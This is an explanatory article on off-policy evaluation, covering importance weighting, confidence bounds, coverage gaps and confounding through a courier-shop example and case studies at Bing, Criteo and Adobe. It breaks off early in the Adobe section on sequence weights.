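# When logged data can show that a risky action need not be tried

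## How records of some actions can be used to judge others

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a rule for choosing actions would perform, using records that people or machines made while following a different rule. It is also part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions from experience of their results. Nobody has to run the new rule to get the estimate, which is useful where a bad rule can be costly or dangerous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists several such fields, including the diagnosis of patients, the automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol, and marketing. A doctor assessing a new treatment would ideally run a randomised trial, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024)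 notes that such trials can be expensive, slow or ethically problematic.

An estimate alone is a poor reason to skip a trial, because it may be wrong by an unknown amount. Thomas and colleagues therefore added a confidence bound, a limit that the true performance lies above, or below, with a stated probability. If the bound is tight enough, old records can show whether a new rule is acceptable. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, described the aim as justified confidence in a policy that nobody has ever used. Sometimes there are too few records for this. Collecting more records of the same sort does not help if they never contain the action in question or if an unrecorded cause has distorted them.

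### A shop with two couriers

Suppose an online shop sends most of its parcels by a reliable courier and is considering switching to a cheaper one that may break more of them. For some months, the shop's computer has chosen the courier for each parcel at random, with a 10% chance of the cheaper one and a 90% chance of the reliable one. It has recorded each parcel's contents, which courier carried it and whether it arrived broken.

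A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation here is the parcel and its destination, and the action is the choice of courier. The random draw is the *logging policy*, the policy in use while the shop collected its records. "Send everything by the cheap courier" is the *target policy*, the one the shop wants to judge and may never have run. A policy's *value* is the average outcome it would produce if the shop ran it. With a broken parcel counted as 1 and an intact one as 0, the value is a breakage rate, so a low value is good. (Much of the literature counts rewards instead, and then a high value is good.)

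The *propensity* of a record is the probability with which the logging policy took the recorded action. It is 0.1 for a parcel that went by the cheap courier and 0.9 for one that went by the reliable courier. *Coverage* is the extent to which the records contain the actions the target policy would take, in the situations where it would take them. If the shop had kept glassware out of the draw and always sent it by the reliable courier, the log would not show how glassware fares with the cheap one. *Confounding* means that an unrecorded cause influenced both the action and the outcome. For example, a packer might notice that a box feels flimsy and give it to the reliable courier whatever the computer has drawn, without recording why. The flimsiness then affects both the choice of courier and the condition in which the parcel arrives.

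The cheap courier has already carried some parcels, but the policy of using it for all of them is untried. The method can evaluate new policies like this one only when they consist of actions already in the records.

### The importance-sampling identity

Write $x$ for the situation, $a$ for the action and $y$ for the outcome, $\mu(a \mid x)$ for the logging policy's probability of an action and $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the target policy's. Then the value of the target policy is

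$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x,a,y} p(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,a)\,y$$

$$\phantom{V(\pi)} = \sum_{x,a,y} p(x)\,\mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,p(y \mid x,a)\,y$$

$$\phantom{V(\pi)} = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\,w\,y\,\right], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}.$$

The first line defines value. The second multiplies and divides by the logging policy's probability, which turns the sum into an average over situations, actions and outcomes as the logging policy generates them. This is the kind of data the shop has. The *importance weight* $w$ is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by that action's propensity. To estimate the value, the shop multiplies each recorded outcome by its weight and averages over all $n$ records.

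For the policy of always using the cheap courier, a cheap-courier parcel has weight 1/0.1 = 10 and a reliable-courier parcel has weight 0. Suppose the log holds 10,000 parcels, of which 1,000 went by the cheap courier and 40 of those arrived broken. The weighted estimate is 40 × 10 / 10,000, or 4%, which is just the breakage rate among the 1,000. The weights become useful when the target policy mixes actions or depends on the parcel. For example, the shop may want to evaluate a policy it has never used, which tosses a fair coin to choose the courier for each parcel. The weights are then 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the cheap courier and 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for the reliable one. If 90 of the 9,000 reliable-courier parcels broke, the estimate for the coin-tossing policy is (40 × 5 + 90 × 0.56) / 10,000, or 2.5%, halfway between the two couriers' rates of 4% and 1%.

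The idea comes from survey sampling. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, studied surveys in which some members of a population are more likely to be sampled than others. Their estimator of a population total divides each sampled value by that member's probability of inclusion, so a household with one chance in fifty stands for fifty households. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*, a paper on Statistics Canada's website, notes that the estimator is unbiased (right on average over repeated samples), but that its variance may be very large when some inclusion probabilities are very small. A log of actions is a sample of the same kind. Each parcel would have one outcome with the cheap courier and another with the reliable one, and the logging policy samples which one the shop sees. *Doubly Robust Policy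 Evaluation and Learning* (2011) calls this kind of weighting "inverse propensity score" and credits it to Horvitz and Thompson.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, brought the method into reinforcement learning, where a policy makes many decisions in a row. They called the logging policy the "behavior policy", a term still widely used, and required it to give every action a non-zero probability in every state. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its decisions, so a long sequence can have an enormous weight. Precup and colleagues also studied a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. If 1,050 parcels had happened to go by the cheap courier and 42 had broken, the ordinary estimate would be 4.2% and the variant 4.0%. The variant is slightly biased in small samples but often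 steadier, because an unusually large weight also appears in the denominator.

Another method uses a model instead of weights. The model predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, and its predictions are averaged over the target policy's choices. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) describes both this method and weighting, along with "doubly robust" estimators, which combine the two and are unbiased if either the outcome model or the propensities are right. If a shop stored its propensities, weighting alone gives an unbiased estimate, and the model is mainly useful for reducing the variance.

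### From an estimate to a bound

How far could the 4% be from the truth? The oldest convenient answer is Hoeffding's inequality of 1963. If the weighted outcomes are independent and lie between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V(\pi) \;\le\; \hat V + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat V$ is the weighted estimate and $\delta$ is the share of error the user will tolerate. In the shop's case $b$ is 10, the largest weight times the worst outcome. With $n$ = 10,000 and $\delta$ = 5% the margin is 12.2 percentage points and the upper bound about 16%. That is a weak result for a thousand observations of the action. The inequality uses only the range of the weighted outcomes, and so allows for the worst variance that numbers between 0 and 10 can have, which is 25. The variance in the log is about 0.4, since nearly all the weighted outcomes are zero.

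Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that takes advantage of this. They stated it for outcomes between 0 and 1. Rescaled to the range from 0 to $b$, and with $S^2$ for the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, it is

$$V(\pi) \;\le\; \hat V + \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

This bound also includes the range, but divides it by $n$ rather than $\sqrt{n}$, so its effect shrinks much faster as records accumulate. For the shop, the first margin is 1.7 percentage points and the second is 0.9, which puts the upper bound at about 6.6%. Subtracting the same margins gives a lower bound of about 1.4%. Each is a one-sided 95% bound with its own 5% risk of error, so the interval between them has at least 90% confidence.

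The bound on breakage depends on how the shop codes its outcomes. Suppose it counts intact parcels instead of broken ones, finds a lower bound on the intact rate, and subtracts that from 100%. The same log and the same inequality then give an upper bound on breakage near 13% instead of 6.6%, because 960 weighted successes vary far more from sample to sample than 40 weighted failures do. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) calculates the effect on the number of records needed for a constructed family of problems with rarely logged actions. If the shop allows a failure rate of $u$ and the safety margin is a fixed fraction of $u$, that number grows as $1/u$ with full logs and as $1/u^2$ when only the weighted successes remain. Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% would thus take about ten times as many records in the first case and about a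 hundred times as many in the second. The paper's remedy, which takes very little effort, is to store the sum of the weights and the sum of the squared weights as well, so that an analyst can recover the better bound.

Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, obtained tighter bounds than the empirical Bernstein by treating the problem as a betting game. The analyst starts with one unit of money and bets on each record at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the new policy were no better than the old one. When the stake reaches $1/\delta$, or twenty units for a 5% risk, the analyst declares the new policy better. If it is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of growing that large. In Wang's experiments on multi-step tasks, older certificates, including the empirical Bernstein kind, either needed 9 to 52 times as many recorded episodes as the betting method or failed. Wang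 also proved that for any given problem there is a minimum expected number of episodes that any sound method needs, whichever estimator it uses. A better inequality can remove only part of an interval's width, because the rest comes from the log.

### Three verdicts

To use a bound in a decision, the shop needs a limit fixed in advance. A *certificate* is a bound that shows which side of that limit the true breakage rate is on. Suppose the shop can accept a breakage rate of up to 10%. The upper bound of 6.6% is below this limit, so the policy is acceptable. If the shop sells porcelain and can tolerate no more than 1%, the lower bound of 1.4% is above the limit, so the policy is harmful, and the shop has learned this without breaking any more plates. If the limit is 5%, it lies between the two bounds and the result is *inconclusive*.

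Bourigault and Bourigault state that an inconclusive result shows only that the procedure has failed to establish the constraint, not that the policy is unsafe. Here the estimate of 4% is below the 5% limit. If the rates stayed as they are, the upper bound would drop below 5% at roughly 45,000 records, or about 1.5 million for a shop using Hoeffding's inequality. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such guarantees, advised delaying deployment when coverage is poor until more data arrive. That is a sensible default, but it favours the existing policy, which may itself be doing harm.

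Two practices can invalidate the verdicts without any visible sign. One is to try many policies on the same log and report the best. Maurer and Pontil showed that replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2K/\delta)$ corrects for $K$ candidates. If the cheap-courier policy had been chosen as the best of 100 candidates with the same largest weight, its upper bound would be 8.5% and its lower bound zero, so the verdict at a limit of 10% would still hold, but the verdict at 1% would not. The other practice is to check the bound every week and stop when it is favourable. The two formulas above assume a sample size fixed beforehand, whereas Wang's betting method allows continuous checking.

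### When the action never appears

If the cheap courier had never carried a parcel, the interval for its breakage rate would run from 0 to 100%, and ten million records of the reliable courier would not narrow it. Building on bounds that Charles Manski published in 1990, Wang states formally that a sound method must assign the worst possible outcome to every action that the logging policy could not have taken. The new policy passes only if it still does better than the old one under that assumption. The interval is narrower when records are missing for only some kinds of parcel. If glassware is 5% of the shop's parcels and never went by the cheap courier, it could add anything from 0 to 5 percentage points to the overall breakage rate.

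The weighted estimate does not reveal this problem and can be badly wrong. If the log had no cheap-courier parcels, every weight would be zero and the estimated breakage rate would be 0%. Counting intact parcels instead would give an estimate of 0% intact, which is equally wrong but errs on the side of caution. Thomas and colleagues proved that, when rewards cannot be negative, their lower bound holds even if some actions are missing from the log, because a missing action can only lower the estimate. An upper bound on harm has no such guarantee. A simple check is the average weight, which should be close to 1 when coverage is complete. It is exactly 1 in the shop's log, but would be 0 without the cheap-courier parcels.

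### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarise the weights in a single figure, the *effective sample size*: the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the policy of always using the cheap courier, 1,000 records have weight 10 and the rest have weight 0, so the figure is 10,000² / 100,000 = 1,000. This equals the number of parcels sent by the cheap courier, which are the only ones that bear on the question. The figure is 3,600 for the coin-tossing policy, which departs less from the logging policy.

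Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and found that its derivation rests on several rough approximations. The exact quantity compares the variances of two estimators and so depends on the outcome under study, but the formula uses only the weights. It would give 1,000 whether none of the shop's cheap-courier parcels had broken or half of them had, although the bounds would differ greatly. It can also never fall below 1, even when the estimator's true variance is infinite. If glassware were missing from the draw, the weights of the other parcels would look no worse, so the formula would not reveal the gap in coverage. Although a low effective sample size is good evidence of a problem, a high one is only weak evidence that there is none.

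### What "need not be tried" means

A policy need not be tried when a trial could not change the decision to accept or reject it, except in the small share of cases where the bound is wrong. Here the limit is 10% and the upper bound is 6.6%. If the shop ran the new policy long enough to learn its breakage rate exactly, it would find a rate below 10%, unless the bound was wrong, and accept the policy, as it would have done without the trial. The 5% means that if the shop could collect its log over and over, at most one log in twenty would produce an upper bound below the true rate. It is not the probability that this particular courier is a bad one, which would also depend on what the shop believed beforehand.

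A trial of the cheap courier might still show which goods break or how customers react. It would also measure the breakage rate more precisely than the log does, but only if it included more than 1,000 parcels, since a trial of that size would be about as informative as the log. At a breakage rate of 4%, sending 10,000 parcels by the cheap courier would break about 400 of them.

Whether a 5% risk is small enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Health economists analyze this using the value of information. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains that the expected cost of uncertainty depends on the probability that the present decision is wrong and the consequences if it is, and that this cost is the most that further research can be worth. A shop may accept 95% confidence where a hospital would not. In this example, raising the confidence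 to 99.9% only raises the upper bound from 6.6% to 8.2%, because $\delta$ enters the bounds only through a logarithm, and the policy still passes at a limit of 10%.

### The assumptions

All of these percentages are conditional on the four assumptions behind the identity being true. They account only for chance in which parcels went by which courier and which of them broke.

1. *Known propensities.* The weights divide by them, so errors in small propensities do the most damage. If the true probability was 2% and the log says 1%, the weight is twice what it should be. A computer that draws at random can store the exact figure. When people made the choices, an analyst has to estimate it.

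2. *Coverage.* The logging policy must have given some probability to every action the target policy would take, in every situation where it would take it. For the bounds above the analyst also needs a known ceiling on the weights.

3. *No confounding.* In Taufiq's wording for the medical case, all the information that clinicians use to make treatment decisions must be in the data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the absence of unmeasured confounders the premise that justifies learning from another policy's records at all.

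4. *An unchanged world.* The mix of situations, and the outcome that each action tends to produce in each of them, must be the same under the new policy as they were in the log.

Confounding is the hardest of these to detect because it can leave the recorded totals unchanged. Suppose half of all the shop's parcels are fragile, the log does not record which, and the packer has been overriding the draw, so that only 200 of the cheap courier's 1,000 parcels were fragile. The courier broke 32 of those (16%) and 8 of the 800 sturdy ones (1%). That is still 40 broken parcels in 1,000, so the estimate is still 4% and the upper bound 6.6%. But if the cheap courier carried everything, half its load would be fragile and it would break 8.5%. This true rate is outside the interval, and a larger log would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. In medicine, confounding can reverse a conclusion,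 as it did with hormone therapy after menopause.

If the shop had recorded fragility, the same parcels would give the right answer. The cheap courier took 200 of 5,000 fragile parcels, a propensity of 4% and a weight of 25, and 800 of 5,000 sturdy ones, a propensity of 16% and a weight of 6.25. The weighted estimate is then (32 × 25 + 8 × 6.25) / 10,000, which is 8.5%. The packer's judgement caused an error only because the log left out what it was based on. If a computer chooses at random and nobody interferes, there is no confounding and the propensities are exact. If doctors or other people made the choices, both assumptions must be justified by an argument from outside the data.

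Randomisation does not make the fourth assumption hold. The cheap courier handled a tenth of the shop's parcels during logging and would handle all of them under the new policy. If its depot cannot cope with ten times the load, the extra parcels will cause more breakages, an effect absent from the log.

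## Advertising thresholds at Bing: too few records or the wrong records

Even a properly randomised log, like the courier shop's, may hold too few records, or many records but hardly any of the actions that matter. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) derives a confidence interval that separates these two problems and applies it to advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

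### Randomising the thresholds

Bing showed some ads in the "mainline", a prominent part of the results page, and others in a sidebar. For each ad, the system multiplied the advertiser's bid by the estimated probability of a click. The ad could enter the mainline only if the result cleared a threshold, which the industry calls a reserve. Lower thresholds put more ads in the mainline. That may bring in more clicks, but too many irrelevant ads can lead users to ignore all ads or switch to a competitor.

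Companies usually judge a new threshold with a live test, or A/B test, in which they give the new system to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. Bottou and colleagues note that such a test typically takes a couple of months and that engineers must build the complete change first. Ordinary logs were a poor substitute. In a sample of 4,000 Bing pages, the second mainline ad got a click on 7.5% of pages when the system predicted many clicks on the top ad, and on 6.2% when it did not. But when the team also split the pages by the predicted clicks on the second ad, the pages with many predicted clicks on the top ad had the lower rate in both groups (15.6% against 18.1%, and 4.8% against 5.1%). The likely reason for the reversal is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad, and the system's predictions partly reflect this.

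The team therefore made Bing randomise. On part of its traffic, the system multiplied all the mainline thresholds by a random factor, drawn afresh for each page. The factor averaged 1, and 95% of the draws lay between 0.52 and 1.74. In five weeks the team recorded 22 million result pages. The random draw was the logging policy. A target policy was a similar draw centred on another value, such as 0.82 for thresholds 18% lower. Each page's weight was

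$$w = \frac{p(m;\,\rho^*)}{p(m;\,1)},$$

where $m$ is the factor recorded for that page and $p(m;\rho)$ is the probability density of $m$ when the draw has mean $\rho$. (The draws were log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.3.) With these weights the team estimated how many mainline ads, how many clicks and how much revenue an average page would have produced at each of a whole range of thresholds.

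To check the estimates, Bing ran a second group of pages of equal size with thresholds about 18% lower. The live results closely matched the team's calculations from the randomised log.

This was a fairly easy test, because the log contained many relevant records. The published settings imply that about 30% of the logged pages had thresholds at least 18% below normal, and that the effective sample size for this target was about 14 million. For thresholds at half their normal level, the effective sample size would have been only about 106,000. The match is good evidence that the weighting works inside the range Bing had explored, but little evidence about thresholds further out.

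The live group's agreement with the estimates also doesn't show how users and advertisers would react in the long term. The team asked what would have happened if neither had responded to the change, so Bing assigned individual pages, rather than people, to the groups. If Bing had lowered its thresholds permanently, advertisers might have changed their bids and users might have learned to skip the ads. Most of these effects would not have appeared in the live group either, so the agreement doesn't show that they are small.

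### Cutting off the largest weights

A log-normal factor can take any positive value, so the log formally covers every threshold, but some of the weights are very large. If the target is a draw centred on 0.5, a page logged with a factor of 0.21 has a weight of about 8,000, so one click on it counts as about 8,000 clicks. A few such pages can dominate the estimate. They also make the sample variance unreliable, along with any interval based on it.

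Bottou and colleagues dealt with this by clipping. They chose a cap $R$ and set every weight at or above it to zero. (In practice they used the fifth-largest weight in the data, although they admit that the theory requires a cap chosen before anyone sees the data.) Clipping throws away part of the value, so the next step is to limit how much. If every outcome $y$ lies between 0 and $M$, the value of the target policy splits into two parts:

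$$V(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\,w\,y\,\mathbf{1}\{w<R\}\big]}_{\text{well covered}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,y\,\mathbf{1}\{w\ge R\}\big]}_{\text{barely covered or missing}}.$$

The log gives a steady estimate $\hat V_R$ of the well-covered part, because no weight in it exceeds $R$. Nobody needs to estimate the other part. It cannot be less than zero, and it cannot be more than $M$ times the probability that the target policy takes an action from the poorly covered region. The log also provides that probability. With complete coverage and no clipping, the weights average 1, so the amount by which the clipped weights fall short of 1 is the missing share:

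$$0 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,y\,\mathbf{1}\{w\ge R\}\big] \;\le\; M\,(1-\bar W), \qquad \bar W = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}\{w<R\}\big].$$

It remains to allow for chance. Let $\varepsilon$ be the sampling margin for the well-covered part and $\xi$ the margin for the average clipped weight $\hat W$, both from the empirical Bernstein bound. Then

$$\hat V_R - \varepsilon \;\le\; V(\pi) \;\le\; \hat V_R + \varepsilon + M\,(1-\hat W+\xi)$$

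with probability at least $1-3\delta$, since the argument uses three one-sided bounds and each can fail with probability $\delta$. The average weight, which for the courier shop was only a warning sign, has become a term in the bound. This makes the interval valid even when the logging policy could never have taken some of the target's actions.

Clipping also tends to make an estimate too low rather than too high, by an amount that the analyst can bound. Without clipping, when rewards cannot be negative, one record with a huge weight can push an estimate far above the truth, but no record can push it equally far below. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) uses this asymmetry and corrects only for overestimates.

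Clipping does not make up for missing records, however. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares estimators, including in tests where the true values are known. Clipping weights at 50 had no effect where the logging policy already kept them below 50. Where larger weights occurred, clipping reduced the median error of plain weighting from 0.111 to 0.090. Doubly robust estimates had errors of about 0.04 with or without clipping.

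### More of the same data, or different data

Bottou and colleagues call the margin $\pm\varepsilon$ the outer confidence interval and the coverage term the inner one. The outer interval reflects the limited number of records, so if it is too wide, the remedy is to collect more data in the same way. The inner interval reflects what the logging policy seldom or never tried, so a wide one is a reason to change the experiment.

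Suppose Bing had wanted to evaluate thresholds at a quarter of their normal level. The fifth-smallest factor among 22 million draws would be about 0.21. A draw centred on 0.25 would fall below that about a third of the time, which would put a third of the target policy beyond the cap. Collecting ten times as many pages with the original draw would still leave about a fifth beyond the cap. Collecting another 22 million pages with the draw centred on 0.5 instead would reduce that share to about 0.3%.

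Knowledge of the system can sometimes narrow the inner interval without new data. Bing users saw the ads on the page but not the thresholds used to select them, and several factors could produce the same set of ads. The team therefore recalculated each weight as a ratio of the probabilities of showing those ads, rather than of drawing that factor. The same log then gave accurate click estimates for a considerably wider range of thresholds. Estimating revenue took an extra step because the threshold could affect the price of a click even when the ads stayed the same.

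Similar reasoning can help decide which systems to test live. At Meta, auctions, filters and business rules intervene between the ranking of ads and what the user sees, so the logs contain no usable propensities. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) replaced the propensities with a model of clicks and a classifier that estimates which ads the old system would rarely have shown. They call the share of such ads among a new system's choices its "cold-start mass". When the data are plentiful and the click model is sound for the other ads, this share is the only source of error left in their error bound. If it is small, the company can trust a ranking of candidate systems based on logs alone. Otherwise it should test them live. The share is less certain than Bing's because it comes from a classifier rather than from known probabilities.

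### Missing coverage and proof of harm

The coverage term appears only in the upper bound, because any missing action might have earned the maximum reward. The lower bound needs no such correction when rewards cannot be negative, as with the bound of Thomas and colleagues. If the log lacks 30% of the target's actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the term adds 0.3 to the upper bound however many records there are. The upper bound would be 0.3 even if every recorded action had earned nothing, so a company whose present system earns 0.25 could never prove from this log that the new one is worse.

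The size of this asymmetry depends on how rare the rewards are. Suppose the target policy would get a click on 2% of pages, both in the cases the log covers and in those it misses. If the log misses 30% of cases, even unlimited data would only place the click rate between 1.4% and 31.4%. The lower bound is close enough to the true rate to show that the policy meets a minimum of 1%, but the upper bound is too high to show that it falls short of any realistic target.

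The difficulty is reversed for rare harms. If 4% of parcels broke and the log lacked 30% of the target's actions, the breakage rate would lie between 2.8% and 32.8%. The courier would fail a limit of 1%, but further records collected the same way, however many, could not show that it meets a limit of 10%. Poor coverage therefore tends to prevent a log of rare successes from showing that a policy is bad, and a log of rare harms from showing that it is safe.

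Bottou and colleagues also used the lower bound to choose settings. An optimiser that maximises the plain estimate may settle on a value with few records in the log, where the estimate is high by luck. Maximising the lower bound avoids this. The team randomised two auction settings at once, recorded 12 million pages over four weeks, and used the data to look for better values for different groups of queries. A further experiment would be most informative where the upper bound is much higher than the lower one, because an untested setting there might be better still.

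### Offline verdicts and live results at Criteo

A company that rejects an idea on offline evidence usually never finds out whether it was right. Criteo, an advertising company that recommends products to shoppers, could check because it had kept records of past live tests. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) analyzed 39 of these tests, covering a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they estimated the new system's effect on clicks using only the old system's log, then compared the estimate with the live result.

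They first found that the rigorous interval was useless at this scale. An action here is a ranked list of products, and the number of possible lists is enormous. Criteo usually wanted to detect a change of about 1%. In one test that the team examined closely, keeping the random error below this level required a cap under 100, but keeping the worst-case coverage term below it required a cap above $10^{23}$, so no cap could do both. Without a cap, the intervals were so wide that the verdict would always have been neutral.

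Gilotte and colleagues therefore stopped bounding the clipped part and made assumptions about it instead. They compared four estimators, each with a cap of 100 and a different assumption about the clipped part. In the table, precision is the share of an estimator's predicted improvements that the live test confirmed. The false-negative rate is how often the estimator missed a real improvement.

| Assumption about the clipped part | Correlation with live results | Precision | False-negative rate |
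|---|---|---|---|
| It earns nothing | −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| It earns as much as the rest of the log | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| It earns as much as the rest of a group of similar cases | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| It earns as much as the rest for the same user and page | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The estimator in the top row is the clipped estimate from Bing without its coverage term. It always underestimated the new system, so treating it as a best guess meant rejecting most of the real improvements. It would have been sound as a lower bound.

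The estimator in the second row can also lead to rejecting a good system, as the team showed with an invented example. Registered customers are 10% of the traffic and bring in 10 units each, while the others bring in 1. A new system raises the figure for registered customers to 12 and leaves the others unchanged, so the true average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the new system behaves most differently towards registered customers, and clipping removes 30% of their weight. Rescaling the remainder gives an estimate of 1.8, which is below the old system's 1.9. The team found changes of this kind in several real tests, where the more local estimators helped.

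The best of the four had a precision of only 0.56, so live tests failed to confirm almost half of its positive predictions. The best correlation and the best precision each have a margin of error of about 0.13. The comparison also covers only systems that Criteo chose to test live, which may differ from the ideas its engineers dropped earlier. Offline estimates of this quality can help a company decide what to test next, but they are weak grounds for skipping a live test.

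Gilotte and colleagues considered wrong rejections much worse than wrong acceptances. If a bad system passes the offline check, the company loses only the time spent on a live test, but if a good system fails the check, the company goes without it until someone tries it again. This reasoning assumes that a live test can do little damage. If a single trial could injure someone, a wrong acceptance might be far more harmful, and it would be a mistake to copy Criteo's preference.

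### A cautious rule for deployment

In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) present the Safe Exploration Algorithm, which trains a new policy on the log of an existing policy that is safe to run. The algorithm deploys the new policy only when the lower bound on the new policy's value is at least as high as the upper bound on the old one's. Until then, users see only the old policy's choices. After a switch, the new policy produces its own records, which may include actions the old one rarely took.

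The authors proved that at any given time the algorithm will avoid deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% at their setting of $\delta = 5\%$, because a wrong switch requires one of the two bounds to fail. But the algorithm checks after every record and evaluates each policy on the same records that trained it, so the 90% does not apply to a whole run without a correction for repeated checking and selection.

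In simulations with text classification and document ranking, Jagerman and colleagues observed no harmful deployment, but their algorithm made slower progress. When simulated users clicked almost at random, it never replaced the old ranking system on two of the three ranking data sets, although a method that experimented freely found improvements there. On the third, the method that experimented freely did worse than the old system at first, so keeping the old system during that period avoided a loss.

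The experiments also included a version that ignored the bounds and only compared the two estimates. It often learned faster than the version with bounds. After 10,000 rounds of one classification task, it had gained 1,936 units of reward over the old policy, compared with 1,083 for the version with bounds. It was also just as safe in every experiment, so these simulations do not show that the bounds prevented any harm. The bounds would be useful in rarer cases or ones where mistakes do more harm, which the experiments did not include.

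### Using logs to improve live tests

Requiring two separate intervals not to overlap is stricter than necessary. When both policies' estimates come from the same log, they share much of their error. A lucky run of eager customers, for example, raises both estimates, and most of that error cancels out in the difference between them. Bottou and colleagues had already recommended estimating the difference directly, and several papers from 2026 apply the idea to live tests.

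In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) ran 10,000 simulated comparisons of two fairly similar systems. Comparing the average results of the two groups in a live test picked the worse system 27.49% of the time, while weighting the log of one system picked it 9.05% of the time. The live averages were more accurate for each system separately, but their errors were independent and so did not cancel when the two were compared. They then designed an estimator for live tests that compares each system with an imaginary one halfway between them. With half as much data, this estimator made no more errors than existing methods.

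Agreement between two systems can also add noise. If both would have shown the same ad, the user's response gives no evidence about which system is better, yet an ordinary live test includes it in both averages. Jeunen (2026) proved in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* that giving such cases less weight never increases the variance, provided that the analyst knows both systems' probabilities and uses the best baseline. The gain is much larger when the systems are similar. In simulations by Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, the variance fell by a factor of 19 for two similar systems, 2.8 for less similar ones and 1.1 for very different ones. Sakhi and colleagues present their method as a way to improve live testing, which they say off-policy evaluation cannot generally replace.

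Old logs can also guide what a live test should try. Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, derived the sampling probabilities that give the most precise comparison between a new policy $\pi_t$ and the present one $\pi_p$:

$$q(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \big|\pi_t(a \mid x)-\pi_p(a \mid x)\big|\,\sqrt{s(x,a)},$$

where $s$ is the expected squared error of a prediction of the outcome. The test thus concentrates on actions about which the policies disagree and whose results are hard to predict. Old logs provide the predictions. In simulations the method was as accurate as an evenly split live test with 39% to 51% of the traffic.

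This design has a drawback for risky actions. Suppose two policies differ only in that one takes action A 6% of the time and action B 1% of the time, while the other does the reverse. If the outcomes are equally hard to predict, the formula assigns half the traffic to A and half to B, far more than either policy would. The test would need fewer users, but each would be much more likely to receive an unusual action. A company worried about harm would have to limit how often the test takes each action.

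### Mild randomisation as a smaller trial

Bing's random factors were a kind of trial, since they put thresholds below half their normal level on about 1.5% of the logged pages, or some 340,000. But Bing scattered these pages among millions of more ordinary ones instead of halving the thresholds for a whole group of pages.

The team measured the effects of randomisation by running the unmodified system on a control group at the same time. Randomisation caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of mainline ads per page. The differences in clicks and revenue were not significant, but revenue was noisy because a few very competitive queries command high prices, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Bottou and colleagues judged the effects acceptable.

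In return, Bing got a randomised log that it could use to evaluate a range of settings, whereas a live test of thresholds 18% lower evaluates only that one. Bing could also use the log to evaluate policies that vary the threshold by query, such as one threshold for "car insurance" and another for a query with little advertising potential. It could even work out in advance what a wider random draw would cost, which helps in planning the next experiment. A company can then move in steps, centring each new draw on a setting that the previous log supported.

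Mild randomisation works well for a threshold because a threshold has intermediate settings, and a slightly lower one should produce only slightly more ads. A choice between two couriers has no intermediate settings, so mild randomisation there means taking the full action in a small share of cases, each of which carries the full risk.

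## An advertising policy at Adobe: a guarantee obtained before deployment

At Bing, each page was a separate decision with its own outcome. Many policies make repeated decisions for the same person, and an early decision can affect later outcomes. For example, an irritating ad today may make someone less likely to click next week. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues, all at Adobe Research, derived a lower confidence bound for such policies and tried it on an advertising problem modelled on one of Adobe's customers.

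### Weights that multiply

A record is now a whole sequence, such as one visitor's 20 visits to a website. For each visit, the log holds the *state* (what the company knew about the visitor at that point), the ad it showed and whether the visitor clicked. The number of decisions, $T$, is the *horizon*. The total reward over the sequence is its *return*, and its weight is the product of the weights of the single decisions:

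$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each recorded action, the weight after 20 steps is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

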